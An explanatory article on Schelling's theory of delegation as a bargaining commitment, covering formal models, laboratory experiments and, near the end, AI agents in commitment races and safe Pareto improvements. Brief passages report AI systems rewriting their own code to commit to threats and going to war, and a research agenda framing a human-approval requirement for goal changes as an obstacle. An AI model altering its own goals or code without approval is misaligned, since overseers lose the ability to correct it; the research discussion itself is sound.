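# Delegation as commitment: Schelling's bargaining agent with limited authority

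## Schelling's argument: how less authority can win a better deal

Delegation as commitment is a bargaining tactic in which a party sends someone else to negotiate and deliberately withholds the power to concede. The party whose interests are at stake, such as a home buyer, a firm or a government, is the principal. Whoever bargains for the principal is the delegate (Schelling's own word was "agent"), and the principal's instructions and limits are the delegate's mandate. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that a narrow mandate often serves the principal better than a wide one, even though a wide mandate includes every move that a narrow one allows. His reason was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind ...". He called binding oneself commitment, which means removing one's later freedom to choose otherwise or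 attaching a penalty to using it.

Schelling had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the book that founded game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, beginning with the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Western Europe after the Second World War. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short memoir of 1993, he recalled seeing the idea at work continually in those negotiations. His fame as a nuclear strategist came later. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, by the historian Philippe Fontaine (2024), traces the essay to negotiations over aid between the United States and its allies. Fontaine also thinks the tactic suits allies better than enemies, because allies regard negotiation as the normal way to deal with each other.

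Game theorists took up the point within a few years. Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with first showing how much depends on whether a player can commit firmly. The dominant theory of the 1950s had assumed that problem away.

### Why bargaining has no natural stopping point

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. Schelling doesn't specify the owner's minimum price, so assume it is $15,000. These are the two sides' reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale.

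That makes the price hard to settle. If the owner holds out for $18,000, the buyer knows that the owner would take $17,000 rather than lose the sale, and the owner can reason the same way if the buyer holds out for $16,000. At any price in the range, at least one side would have conceded more, and both know it. One side eventually concedes because it expects the other not to, and the other holds firm because it expects the first to concede. Economists already knew that the outcome between a single buyer and a single seller was indeterminate in this sense. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, and he confined himself to the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other.

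### The house and the absent directors

The buyer can announce that $16,000 is the limit, but the owner knows what the house is worth to the buyer and has no reason to believe it. Schelling proposed that the buyer make the announcement true by making the limit binding.

His first device was a bet. The buyer signs an enforceable wager with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer, so the buyer would walk away. An owner who has seen the wager can only take $16,000 or keep the house. A forfeit of $1,000 would be too small, because the buyer would still be willing to pay up to $19,000, and the owner could work that out. To rule out every price above $16,000, the forfeit has to be at least $4,000, the buyer's whole gain at that price.

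A delegate can do the same job without a wager. Suppose a board of directors authorises its delegate to pay up to $16,000, and the board's own rules prevent it from meeting again for several months. Even if the owner persuades the delegate that the price should be higher, the delegate can't offer more. With the owner's reservation price at $15,000, a sale at $16,000 gives the buyer's side $4,000 of the $5,000 total gain.

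The result depends on four conditions. The delegate must be unable to exceed the mandate, or the owner will simply press harder. The directors must be unable to change the mandate in time, or the owner can keep bargaining with them. The owner must know both of these facts before choosing, because a limit the owner can't see reduces the board's flexibility without influencing the owner's choice. Finally, the owner must still be free to choose. If the owner had made an equally binding commitment to $19,000 before the delegate arrived, the board's limit would only guarantee that no sale took place.

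Schelling added two further cautions. First, the mandate may demand more than the other side can concede. If the owner's reservation price were $17,000, a sale would still create $3,000 of gain, but the $16,000 limit would prevent the sale and all of that gain would be lost. Second, the manoeuvre may anger the owner so much that he refuses out of spite, though Schelling mentioned this possibility only in passing. He also acknowledged that the example was artificial. Neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to bind themselves, and he thought the open questions were mostly empirical: who can commit, by what means, and with what assurance that the other side will understand.

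### Fixed instructions, or a delegate with other interests

Schelling separated two ways in which a delegate can create a commitment, and they work quite differently.

One way is to give the agent instructions that are visibly difficult or impossible to change, as the directors did. Schelling's main political example was the United States government negotiating over tariffs or the use of foreign aid. If the executive branch is free to strike the best bargain it can, its partners expect it to give way rather than break off the talks. If a law fixes its position, and everyone can see that Congress will not reconvene in time to amend the law, it can hold that position. A messenger who carries an offer to a distant place shortly before a deadline has the same advantage, because nobody can send for new instructions in time.

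Union leaders can achieve something similar by reducing their own authority. Suppose they want a wage of $2 an hour and expect management to offer $1.60. They persuade the members that the firm can afford $2, and perhaps that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The leaders then can't accept $1.60 without losing their posts or their control over the members, and management faces a strike that the leaders can't call off. Schelling offered this only as a plausible reading of what unions do, and admitted that an outsider can seldom tell whether they do it by calculation, instinct or accident. Zeckhauser (1989), in *Reflections on Thomas Schelling*, likewise supposes that gifted negotiators may have understood such principles unconsciously.

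Political scientists now use the name "Schelling conjecture" for the claim that constraints at home strengthen a negotiator abroad. Sophie Meunier and her co-authors apply it to trade talks between the European Union and the United States, and attribute the Union's frequent successes to the bargaining power that its unusual institutions give its negotiators. Many other factors, including market size, also affect trade talks, so the case illustrates the conjecture more than it proves it.

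The other route, which needs no instructions, is to hand the matter to a delegate who has full authority to settle but different reasons from the principal's for settling or refusing. Schelling's example was car insurance. A private motorist's threat to sue over a modest claim is not very convincing, and the motorist gains by letting an insurance company make it instead. The company's threat is more convincing because it will face many more accidents, and backing down would hurt its reputation in those later cases. Schelling also described a purer form, in which the delegate's pay or business reputation depends on carrying out the threat and the delegate bears none of the further costs of doing so.

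If the delegate has fixed instructions, the opponent must be sure what they allow and that nobody can amend them in time. If the delegate has interests of its own, the opponent must be sure what those interests are and that the principal cannot take the decision back. In the insurance case, the principal, rather than the delegate, ends up with less authority.

### Giving away a move

Schelling returned to this other route in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which reprints the essay as a chapter. Under the heading "Delegation", he analyzed it with a small game between two players, Row and Column. Column chooses first, between I and II. Row sees the choice and replies with i or ii. A third party makes no choice but receives a payoff that depends on what the other two do.

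| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Reply is i | Row 5, Column 3, third party 2 | Row 0, Column 2, third party 1 |
| Reply is ii | Row 0, Column 4, third party 1 | Row 1, Column 5, third party 0 |

Suppose Row replies for itself. If Column chooses I, Row compares 5 with 0 and replies i, which gives Column 3. If Column chooses II, Row compares 0 with 1 and replies ii, which gives Column 5. Column can work this out in advance, so it chooses II, and Row ends up with 1.

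Row would like to threaten to answer II with i. If Column believed this, it would expect only 2 from II, and I would be the better choice. But the threat is not credible, meaning that Column has no reason to believe it. Once Column has chosen II, carrying out the threat would give Row 0 instead of 1.

Now suppose Row irrevocably hands the choice of reply to the third party. If Column chooses I, the third party compares 2 with 1 and replies i. If Column chooses II, the third party compares 1 with 0 and again replies i. Column therefore expects 3 from I and 2 from II, so it chooses I, and Row receives 5. Column can see that the third party prefers i in every case, so the third party has no need to make threats or be stubborn.

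Row still gains even if it has to pay the third party for the service. If the third party's payoffs come out of Row's own, Row keeps 5 minus 2, or 3, which is better than the 1 it would get by deciding for itself.

The paid version depends on Row giving up the move "irrevocably". If Column chose II anyway to test the arrangement, the third party's reply of i would leave Row with 0 minus 1, a loss of 1, while a reply of ii would give Row 1. Row would gain 2 from the switch and the third party would lose only 1, so both would profit if Row bought the move back for between 1 and 2. If Column expected this, it would choose II with confidence, and the delegation would have achieved nothing.

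Schelling applies the same logic to guards, extortionists and military commanders. Their known dispositions make a threat believable even when their principal might have been unwilling to carry it out.

### Protection against threats

Besides helping an agent win concessions, a narrow mandate can keep the other side from extracting them, because nobody gains by threatening a person who has no power to give in.

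Suppose two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one considers threatening a punitive tariff on some other product unless it gets its way. The threat works only if the other country's delegates can respond to it. If their instructions cover only cheese and cars, and don't even allow them to take notice of other goods, the first country has to save the threat for another occasion.

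Schelling used numbers in a related case to show how much a restricted agenda can be worth. Two projects each cost 3. Each is worth 2 to a party A and 4 to a party B, and only one party can carry out each project. If the parties discuss the projects separately, B pays for both, because A would never spend 3 to gain 2, even if B threatened to leave a project undone. A then gains 4 and B gains 2. If B can join the two negotiations, it can refuse to do either project unless A takes on one of them. A accepts, because it would spend 3 and get benefits of 4. A's net gain falls from 4 to 1, and B's rises from 2 to 5. A would therefore do well to send a delegate with authority over only one project.

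Schelling collected everyday examples of this. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock. Banks put time locks on their vaults. Yale, where he taught, did not let instructors change a course grade once they had recorded it, which protected them from pressure by students. When a firm gives its unpaid bills to a collection agency, debtors still receive demands but can no longer reach the firm with pleas or threats.

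The order of events matters in all of these cases. The driver's sign deters a robber who reads it before drawing a gun. Once a robber has committed to a threat, he may carry it out even if the victim turns out to be powerless to comply. Schelling made the same point about being out of town, which helps if the would-be threatener knows about it beforehand, but not if the threat is already in force when the messenger arrives.

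### What the other side can do

An opponent who meets a delegate with no authority can look for the person who has it. In Schelling's wager, the owner of the house can offer the third party who holds the bet a small sum to release the buyer. If the third party refuses, the owner will sell for $16,000, the buyer will forfeit nothing, and the third party will have missed the small sum. So the third party accepts, and the owner and the buyer are back where they began. Contracts of this kind mostly move the negotiation to other people, in the hope that they are harder to reach or less inclined to concede. The absent directors are a better device than the bet for this reason. A buyer who has to rely on bets could make them with many people, so that negotiating with them all would not be worthwhile. Schelling also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such commitments and depend on their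 reputation for never renegotiating.

The opponent can also argue about what the mandate means. If a delegate may agree only to a wage rise in line with "productivity", the opponent can show that productivity has several definitions and that one of them permits the deal on offer. This can weaken the commitment against the delegate's wishes. Sometimes, though, the delegate has already decided to concede a little and welcomes a way to do so that doesn't look like surrender. The opponent should then help supply the excuse, even though it means giving up the chance to treat the concession as proof of weakness. Whoever drafts the mandate therefore faces a trade-off. Schelling observed that an odd figure such as $2.07½ an hour is hard to defend as a final position, and that a principle such as profit sharing is easier to defend. However, principles are also much easier to reinterpret than figures.

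The opponent can also bring new subjects into the talks. A union that has staked its reputation on a particular wage can take part of the settlement in fringe benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly rate, so no one can tell exactly how far it retreated. The owner of the house might accept $16,000 for the building and ask a generous price for the furniture. Such a way out weakens the original commitment because both sides know it exists. The principal can guard against this by narrowing the delegate's mandate further, since a delegate with no authority to buy furniture cannot agree to such a deal.

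When a commitment depends on an audience, as it does for union leaders who answer to their members, the opponent can try to keep the negotiations secret from that audience. Staking one's reputation on a demand works as a commitment only if both the opening demand and the final terms are public. If both sides fear that public pledges will lock them into incompatible positions, they may agree to keep the negotiations secret.

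## Formal models: secret mandates, renegotiation and two-sided commitment

The buyer in Schelling's house example gains because the owner can see the board's limit and the board can't change it in time. From the 1980s, economists modeled both conditions mathematically. Most replaced the board's instruction with a contract that pays the delegate according to the outcome, then asked what happens if the contract is public, secret or open to revision.

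### Public contracts

In 1991, Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai proved a central result on public contracts. In their model, every principal hires a delegate before a game that the principals could play themselves. Everyone can read the contracts, nobody can revise them, and no delegate can shirk or hide information. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (Cai and Cont, 2001) summarises the result: the principals can reach any Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game, meaning any outcome in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse.

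A target contract pays the delegate only for reaching one specified result. If the buyer and the owner of the house both pay their delegates only for a sale at exactly $17,000, neither delegate has a reason to hold out for another price. Neither principal gains by switching alone to a different target, because then no sale would take place. The same is true if both contracts specify $15,500 or $19,500. In *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, Polo and Tedeschi proved more generally that every outcome that gives each side at least its guaranteed minimum can be an equilibrium.

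A visible mandate can change the result, as Schelling claimed, but it may not favour the party that uses it. The buyer picks the price if only the buyer can send a bound delegate, but if both sides can, the models allow almost any price.

### Secret contracts

Most real contracts between principals and delegates are private. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) states Michael Katz's 1991 result that if the other side can't see the contract, the game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegates as without them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by deviating alone. The opponent responds to what it believes the contract says, so secretly rewriting the contract can't change the opponent's move. The principal may as well write the contract that best suits the move it expects.

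Schelling's game between Row and Column illustrates this. He did not work out the secret case, so the figures here are a new calculation from his payoffs. Suppose Row can delegate its reply to the third party free of charge, but Column can't see whether it has done so. Column gets 3 by conceding (choosing I), whether or not Row has delegated. If Column chooses II, it gets 2 if Row has delegated and 5 if Row has not. Column therefore concedes only if it thinks the chance that Row has delegated is at least two thirds.

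In one equilibrium, Row delegates, Column concedes, and Row gets 5, the most it can get. But Row would also get 5 by keeping the reply, and if Column chose II instead, Row would get 1 by keeping it and 0 by delegating. Delegating is therefore weakly dominated, meaning it is never better than keeping the reply and sometimes worse, so Column has little reason to expect it. In the other equilibrium, Row keeps the reply, Column chooses II, and Row gets 1.

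Now suppose the third party's share comes out of Row's payoff. Row then gains 2 by secretly not delegating, whatever Column does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if Column concedes, and 1 instead of −1 if Column doesn't. Column foresees this and chooses II, so Row ends up with 1. Row got 3 from the same paid arrangement when Column could see the delegation.

Secret delegation can still help Row under Katz's theorem. Without a delegate, Column's concession is already a Nash equilibrium outcome, but it rests on a threat that Row would not carry out, and economists usually discard such equilibria. A delegate with the right contract would carry out the threat. Katz, and later Fershtman and Kalai (1997), gave examples in which secret delegation works this way in some equilibria. Koçkesen and Ok asked when to expect this.

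Koçkesen and Ok assumed that the opponent can see that the principal has hired someone, but not on what terms. In their example, a proposer offers either $1 or $5 out of $6, and a rejected offer leaves both sides with nothing. A responder who bargains in person accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1. The responder could instead hire a delegate for less than $4, under either a tough contract that rewards rejecting the low offer or a weak one that rewards accepting any offer. A responder who intended to accept $1 would not pay for a delegate, so a proposer who meets a delegate should infer that the contract is tough and offer $5. Koçkesen and Ok generalised this result to a large class of games with sequential moves, provided that hiring is cheap enough and nobody renegotiates.

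The inference is weaker when people have ordinary reasons to hire a representative, such as expertise or lack of time. A seller who meets a buyer's lawyer learns little about the lawyer's limits. In some equilibria, the responder hires nobody because the proposer would take an unexpected delegate for a mistake and still offer $1. Koçkesen and Ok set these equilibria aside, arguing that hiring is too deliberate to be a mistake. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (Koçkesen 2007) found that when both sides have secret contracts, delegation can support any Nash outcome that gives both players more than their guaranteed minimum, including some that are better for both than playing in person.

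### Rewriting the mandate afterwards

A public mandate is worth little if the principal can revise it freely, as Row's temptation to buy back its move from the third party showed. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, explain why this problem is general. A delegate influences the opponent by being ready to act against the principal's interest, such as by rejecting a low offer that the principal would be better off accepting. Once the opponent has made that offer, the principal and the delegate can both gain by renegotiating the contract.

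Commitment survives only if something obstructs renegotiation of the delegate's contract. In one of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, the obstacle is that the principal can't see the proposer's offer. The proposer offers 1 or 2 out of 3. The responder's delegate keeps what the proposer pays, but owes the principal 2 after accepting and 0.5 after rejecting. The delegate rejects an offer of 1, because accepting would lose it 1 and rejecting loses it only 0.5. It accepts an offer of 2 and breaks even, so the proposer offers 2. After a low offer the delegate would like to renegotiate, but the principal suspects that the offer was really the high one and refuses to take less than 2. In a superficially similar game, the commitment fails even though the principal can't see the opponent's move, because the delegate can propose a flat payment that beats the old contract whatever the opponent did.

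Delay is another obstacle to renegotiation. In *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, Bester and Sákovics (2001) modelled a seller's intermediary who can break off talks with the buyer to renegotiate the contract. The time this takes preserves part of the commitment, and they found that the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough. Schelling's board, which can't meet for months, is an extreme case of such delay.

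Polo and Tedeschi disagreed with Katz's view that secret renegotiation would be as damaging as a secret contract. They showed that if side payments waste some money, however little, and waste more as they grow, principals can write contracts that neither they nor their delegates would find worth revising. This result makes the commitment look more robust than Katz suggested, but it requires principals to tailor their contracts exactly to the intended outcome.

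### A delegate who also has to work

In the models so far, the delegate only chooses moves. Cai and Cont also model the delegate's effort. In their model, a seller hires a delegate whose effort she can't observe, and neither of them knows at first how much the buyer is willing to pay. The delegate learns this on meeting the buyer, but the seller sees only the revenue. The contract is public and fixed, and the delegate and the buyer can't collude.

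If the seller knew the buyer's valuation, she could set a target price equal to it and take the whole gain from trade. Cai and Cont studied the case where she doesn't know it, using a contract that sets a minimum price and pays the delegate a commission on anything above it. The minimum strengthens the delegate's bargaining position, but it also prevents a sale to any buyer who values the good at less. In one numerical example, the delegate fails to reach a deal 39% of the time, and 16% of the total gain from trade is lost. The seller still expects over 65% more than she would without using the contract strategically.

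The right balance between the minimum price and the delegate's incentives depends on what the delegate's effort does. If effort improves haggling, a higher minimum price goes with weaker incentives to work. If effort finds more buyers, a higher minimum price can go with either stronger or weaker incentives. Cai and Cont suggest that American car dealers use a version of this contract. Dealers pay commissions on the margin over a car's invoice price, which is usually above what the dealer actually paid, so sales staff have no incentive to sell below the invoice price.

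### When both sides bind themselves

Suppose the buyer and the owner each post a letter announcing a binding limit, and the letters cross. Each has committed without knowing what the other has done, and by the time they find out, neither can concede.

The house example can show how likely this is. The following calculation is an extension of Schelling's figures, not his own. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the owner would take $15,000, and they settle at $17,500 if neither is bound. A bound buyer insists on $16,000 and a bound owner on $19,000. The gains are then:

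| | Owner commits to $19,000 | Owner stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer commits to $16,000 | No sale, nobody gains | Buyer $4,000, owner $1,000 |
| Buyer stays free | Buyer $1,000, owner $4,000 | $2,500 each |

If the two choose simultaneously, there are two equilibria in which one commits and the other doesn't, and the players have no basis in the game for expecting one rather than the other. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits with a probability *p* that makes the other indifferent between committing and staying free. Committing is worth 4,000(1 − *p*), and staying free is worth 1,000*p* + 2,500(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.6. Both then commit, and the sale fails, 36% of the time, and each side's expected payoff is $1,600. Both would be better off if neither could commit, since each would get $2,500. But neither would want to give up the option alone, because the other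 would commit and leave it with $1,000.

Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, as described in Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (2011), allows for commitments that may not hold. Two bargainers make demands at the same time, and if the demands clash, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. Breakdown is a greater problem when commitments are unlikely to hold, because a bargainer who will probably be able to retreat risks less by asking for too much. In Dutta's simplified version, a bargainer who backs down loses either nothing or a prohibitive amount. If the chance of the prohibitive loss is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement. When that chance is 40%, there is an equilibrium in which each side demands 70% of the gain and the talks fail 16% of the time.

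These results depend heavily on the all-or-nothing costs. Dutta also considered a cost that could be anywhere from zero to prohibitive, is the same for both sides, and that both sides learn almost exactly before deciding whether to retreat. Disagreement then disappears, because a greedier demand makes the opponent more likely to hold firm. In Dutta (2023), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, the parties can also try again after a clash, and those who can talk themselves out of wasteful plans agree at once. The 36% failure rate for the house therefore applies to unbreakable commitments with no second round, and is not a forecast for ordinary bargaining.

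### Commitment races

In the house game, timing can decide the outcome instead of chance. If the buyer's limit reaches the owner before the owner has committed, the buyer gains $4,000 and the owner $1,000. Each would pay up to $3,000 to be first rather than second. This creates a commitment race, in which each wants to commit a little sooner than the other, and both end up choosing limits before either knows the other's reservation price or whether the other is already bound.

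In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that advanced AI systems could fall into commitment races. His argument concerns agents that care only about the consequences of their actions and ignore how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to yield, and will yield to a credible threat. It therefore gains by committing before others do. An agent counts as committing first if it commits before it learns, or works out, what the other has committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time.

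In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish bullies severely. Because they define a fair split slightly differently, each later treats the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to war. Kokotajlo argued that even systems this capable may not yet be wise enough to avoid such mistakes when they commit, because the advantage of committing early pushes them to do it before they have learned and thought enough. He suggested that threats may be fairly rare among people because people can't easily bind themselves and have reputations to protect, whereas an AI system could "just alter the code". He held these claims loosely and said he wasn't certain the problem was a big one.

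### Delay, conditions and foresight

A waiting period would help with letters that cross. A public register could make commitments binding only after a week and let whoever registers second withdraw if the earlier commitment stands. If the buyer registers $16,000 on Monday and the owner registers $19,000 on Tuesday, the owner withdraws and the sale goes ahead at $16,000. This avoids the breakdown, but it rewards the buyer for being a day earlier, so both still have a reason to rush to the register. The scheme also fails if they can bind themselves somewhere else.

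Conditional commitments don't remove the problem either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two people let AI assistants arrange a meeting. Each assistant runs a program that can read the other's code. One person prefers the first time slot and the other the second, but both would rather meet in a third slot than not at all. Each wrongly expects the other to submit a program that asks for its favourite slot but gives way to an opponent that never does. So each submits a program that never gives way, although conditional programs were available, and they don't meet.

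*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay from April 2025, gives a more optimistic view (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). It argues that agents need not rush to commit, because an agent can refuse to look at the other's commitment until it has carefully chosen a moderate one of its own. Penalties for overlapping demands could also be small. Under the essay's proposed rule, if both sides claimed 51% of a pie, each would get 47%.

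Within days the author found a possibly fatal flaw. A careful agent might benefit from making an exception for opponents that bound themselves before they could have known about the exception. It would then give in to those opponents, so hasty commitment would again be rewarded. This objection weakens the case for graduated penalties less than the claim that nobody would race to commit, since the penalties still limit the damage when demands overlap only a little.

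### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach leaves the bargaining as it is and makes a clash less harmful. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries that want the same desert and leave the decision to expert commissions. If both commissions send troops, there is a war and each country's payoff is −3. The governments can't predict what the commissions will do, but they can instruct them to choose only between sending an unarmed leader to claim the desert and not claiming it, and to treat a clash between leaders as if its payoff were −3. The commissions then face the same problem as before and should make the same choices. If both send leaders, however, there is no war, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The payoffs of all other outcomes are unchanged.

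A safe Pareto improvement is a change of instructions that leaves no principal worse off, however the delegates play. The instructions must be public and binding, and must apply only if the other side gives matching ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way.

The same approach can be applied to the house, though they don't do this themselves. Each side's delegate decides whether to commit. If both do, the house still sells for $17,500, but the principals reward their delegates as if the sale had failed. The delegates' incentives don't change, so both still commit 36% of the time. Each principal now expects $2,500 instead of $1,600.

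Both sides must still agree on the fallback price, which could become a new bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each player will be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to secure the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. One assumption is that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. In the meeting example, this guarantee gets the players the third slot. In the house example it guarantees nothing, because a sale at $20,000 is efficient and leaves the buyer with no gain. The guarantee is valuable when failure is worse than giving in completely, as it often is in war.

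The Center on Long-Term Risk (2026), in its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, applies the idea to AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before seeing what the other has done. The systems might agree in advance to honour the result of a simulated war rather than fight a real one. The Center acknowledges that making conflict less destructive could tempt each side to demand more. One answer is for each side to take part only if the other demands no more than it would have without the agreement. The Center expects capable systems to use such agreements by default, but worries that early commitments could rule them out. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its goals without human approval, which would block a useful change when no human can be reached.

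### Does a self-binding agent need a delegate?

Schelling's buyer sends a delegate because a promise to stand firm is hard to believe. For simple commitments, an AI system that can rewrite its own code largely avoids the need for a delegate, but only if the other side can verify the new code and the system cannot change it back. If the system instead binds a successor or a subagent, that program is effectively a delegate.

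Safe Pareto improvements are another reason to keep the two apart, because the delegates in the house example must fear a clash that no longer hurts their principals. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies players who bargain for themselves in a substitute game with the same structure and better real payoffs. Its reasoning implies that no such game exists for the house, because sales at $16,000 and $19,000 already divide the whole $5,000. Those payoffs can't improve for both sides, and keeping the structure then fixes the payoff from a failed sale at zero as well. The paper's solution for such cases is for the players to sell a third party a security whose value depends on how the bargaining ends.

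## Experiments with human and AI negotiators

Most laboratory tests of delegated bargaining use the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive amount. But people often reject offers below 20% of the sum, and about half of proposers offer an equal split, according to Haruvy and Roth's *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022).

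In this game, Schelling's argument applies to the responder. The proposer's offer is already final, so a delegate can't make it firmer. The responder moves last and would gain from a visible, binding commitment to refuse a small share.

### Delegates who propose and delegates who respond

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, let players bargain through delegates who earned more when they got their principals a better deal. The experimenters funded the delegates' pay separately, so using a delegate didn't reduce the sum being divided. Proposers with delegates got a larger share, whether delegation was required or optional.

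Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) report in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that using a delegate raised the responder's share when the proposer could see the delegate's incentives. Delegation that the proposer couldn't observe lowered the responder's share, because proposers expected the delegate to accept harsh offers. Among experiments with human delegates, this comparison comes closest to testing Schelling's claim, since it varies whether the opponent can see the mandate.

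The loss from hidden delegation fits poorly with Koçkesen and Ok's argument that a proposer should take the hiring of a delegate as a sign of a tough contract. Proposers in the experiment drew the opposite conclusion. Koçkesen and Ok's inference may be too subtle for people playing an unfamiliar game, and it is not justified if the responder had no choice about hiring.

### Shifted blame

Fershtman and Gneezy pointed out that the proposer's gain can't come from commitment. The proposer may gain because responders no longer blame the proposer for a low offer, or because they don't want to punish the delegate.

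Sutan and Vranceanu, in *Lying about Delegation*, explored this with 255 participants in Dijon in late 2014. A proposer had 200 units to divide and could either let a delegate choose the offer or choose it personally. A proposer who chose personally could admit it or falsely claim that the delegate had decided. If the responder accepted, the payoffs were:

| | Proposer | Delegate | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|
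| Delegate makes the low offer | 140 | 30 | 30 |
| Delegate makes the high offer | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Proposer decides and admits it | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| Proposer decides and blames the delegate | 160 | 10 | 30 |

The responder saw only the offer and the proposer's message, so could not tell whether a low offer came from a real delegate or from a proposer who was lying about having delegated. Many proposers lied. Responders accepted low offers more readily when lying was possible, and most readily when delegates could refuse to act as scapegoats. A fifth of those delegates did refuse. Perhaps the claim to have delegated was more believable when the delegate could have objected. The experiment matters for Schelling's argument because it shows how tempting it is to fake a delegation that nobody can check. Proposers earned 160 by lying and at most 140 by delegating honestly.

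Other experiments found no such advantage for the proposer. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) required proposers to hire delegates from a competitive market. These delegates made significantly more generous offers than principals did when bargaining for themselves. They concluded that the responder's power to reject and the form of the delegate's contract influence the outcome.

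Haruvy and Roth recruited 40 people for each version of a game in which the delegate had no stake in the result. In some versions the delegate had to pass on the proposer's offer unchanged, and in others the delegate had some or complete freedom. If responders were shifting blame to the delegate, they should have accepted lower offers when the delegate was free to choose, but their lowest acceptable offers were statistically similar in every version. Blame-shifting therefore seems to depend on the details of the game, and it isn't a reliable benefit of sending a delegate.

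### Price limits and failed talks

Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, asked why bargaining works so well in the laboratory and fails so often elsewhere. They answered that principals usually bargain face to face in the laboratory but send delegates in real life. In their experiment, each side privately knew what the good was worth or cost. A principal set a binding price limit and spent two minutes briefing a delegate, who then went to another room to bargain.

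Delegation made bargaining less efficient. Haruvy and Roth report that talks failed 6% of the time face to face and roughly 15% of the time when a principal could instruct the delegate only once. The delegate's pay had little effect, because principals whose delegates earned a fixed fee, and so had no reason to haggle, compensated by setting tighter limits. These limits were the main cause of failed talks. Schelling had warned that a mandate may be too demanding, and here the principals had to set their limits without knowing the other side's reservation price.

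In another version, principals and delegates could consult four times, and the side with a delegate got an even larger share. Schelling's reasoning would suggest a smaller share, at least if the opponent knew about the consultations, because a principal who can change the instructions is less committed. But the extra meetings also let delegates report what they had learned, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of being able to change the instructions.

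A limit can also influence a delegate who never reaches it. Haruvy and Roth found that delegates treated a maximum or minimum offer much like a suggested offer. A buyer who authorises up to $16,000 may therefore get a delegate who aims for a price near that, even if the seller would have taken less.

### Commitments without delegates

Chlaß and Miettinen tested visible commitments that the players made themselves. Two players divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary version, the responder privately set a lowest acceptable offer. In a second version, the proposer saw this minimum before making an offer, and the responder could not go below it. A selfish responder should then have demanded 10, leaving the proposer with 2.

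Responders instead committed to about half. Visibility gave them power, but they used much less of it than the theory predicts, and they demanded less than proposers do in the ordinary game.

In a third version, both players could commit simultaneously. A proposer gains nothing by committing, because she can wait and offer exactly the responder's minimum. Proposers committed anyway, also to about half. Because the two limits were compatible, players lost almost no money in the later rounds of either commitment game, while failures remained common in the ordinary game. The clash that prevents 36% of sales in the house example largely disappeared. That is encouraging, but these players all knew the size of the sum and could see where the middle was, whereas a buyer and an owner with private reservation prices don't know the midpoint between them.

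Chen and colleagues (2024), whose study Chlaß and Miettinen describe, let responders choose both a minimum and a penalty for accepting less. As with the forfeit in Schelling's wager, the commitment is credible only if the penalty is large enough. Proposers conceded more to credible commitments than to weak ones, as Schelling would expect. But because responders chose their own penalties, those who chose high ones may have differed in other ways too.

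Evidence from simulated markets is less favourable to the theory. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), the owners of two competing firms could pay their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. In theory, the bonus commits a firm to aggressive production and owners should choose it, but they rarely did. This was sensible, because the commitment is worth making only if the rival manager reacts to it, and managers with unequal contracts didn't respond as the theory predicts.

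### Which conditions an AI agent meets

A buyer can give an AI agent a very precise mandate, such as to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer can write this limit into the prompt, the text that tells the underlying language model what to do, but then it holds only if the model follows it. Ordinary software around the model, such as a payment system that rejects any higher price, can enforce the limit whatever the model writes.

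Schelling's other conditions are harder to satisfy. The directors in his example couldn't meet for months, but the user of an AI agent can rewrite its prompt in seconds. The other side normally sees only the agent's messages, and an agent's claim that its limit is $16,000 is no more proof than the same claim from a human buyer. And if both sides send agents with fixed limits, they may be unable to agree, which is the bad outcome of a commitment race.

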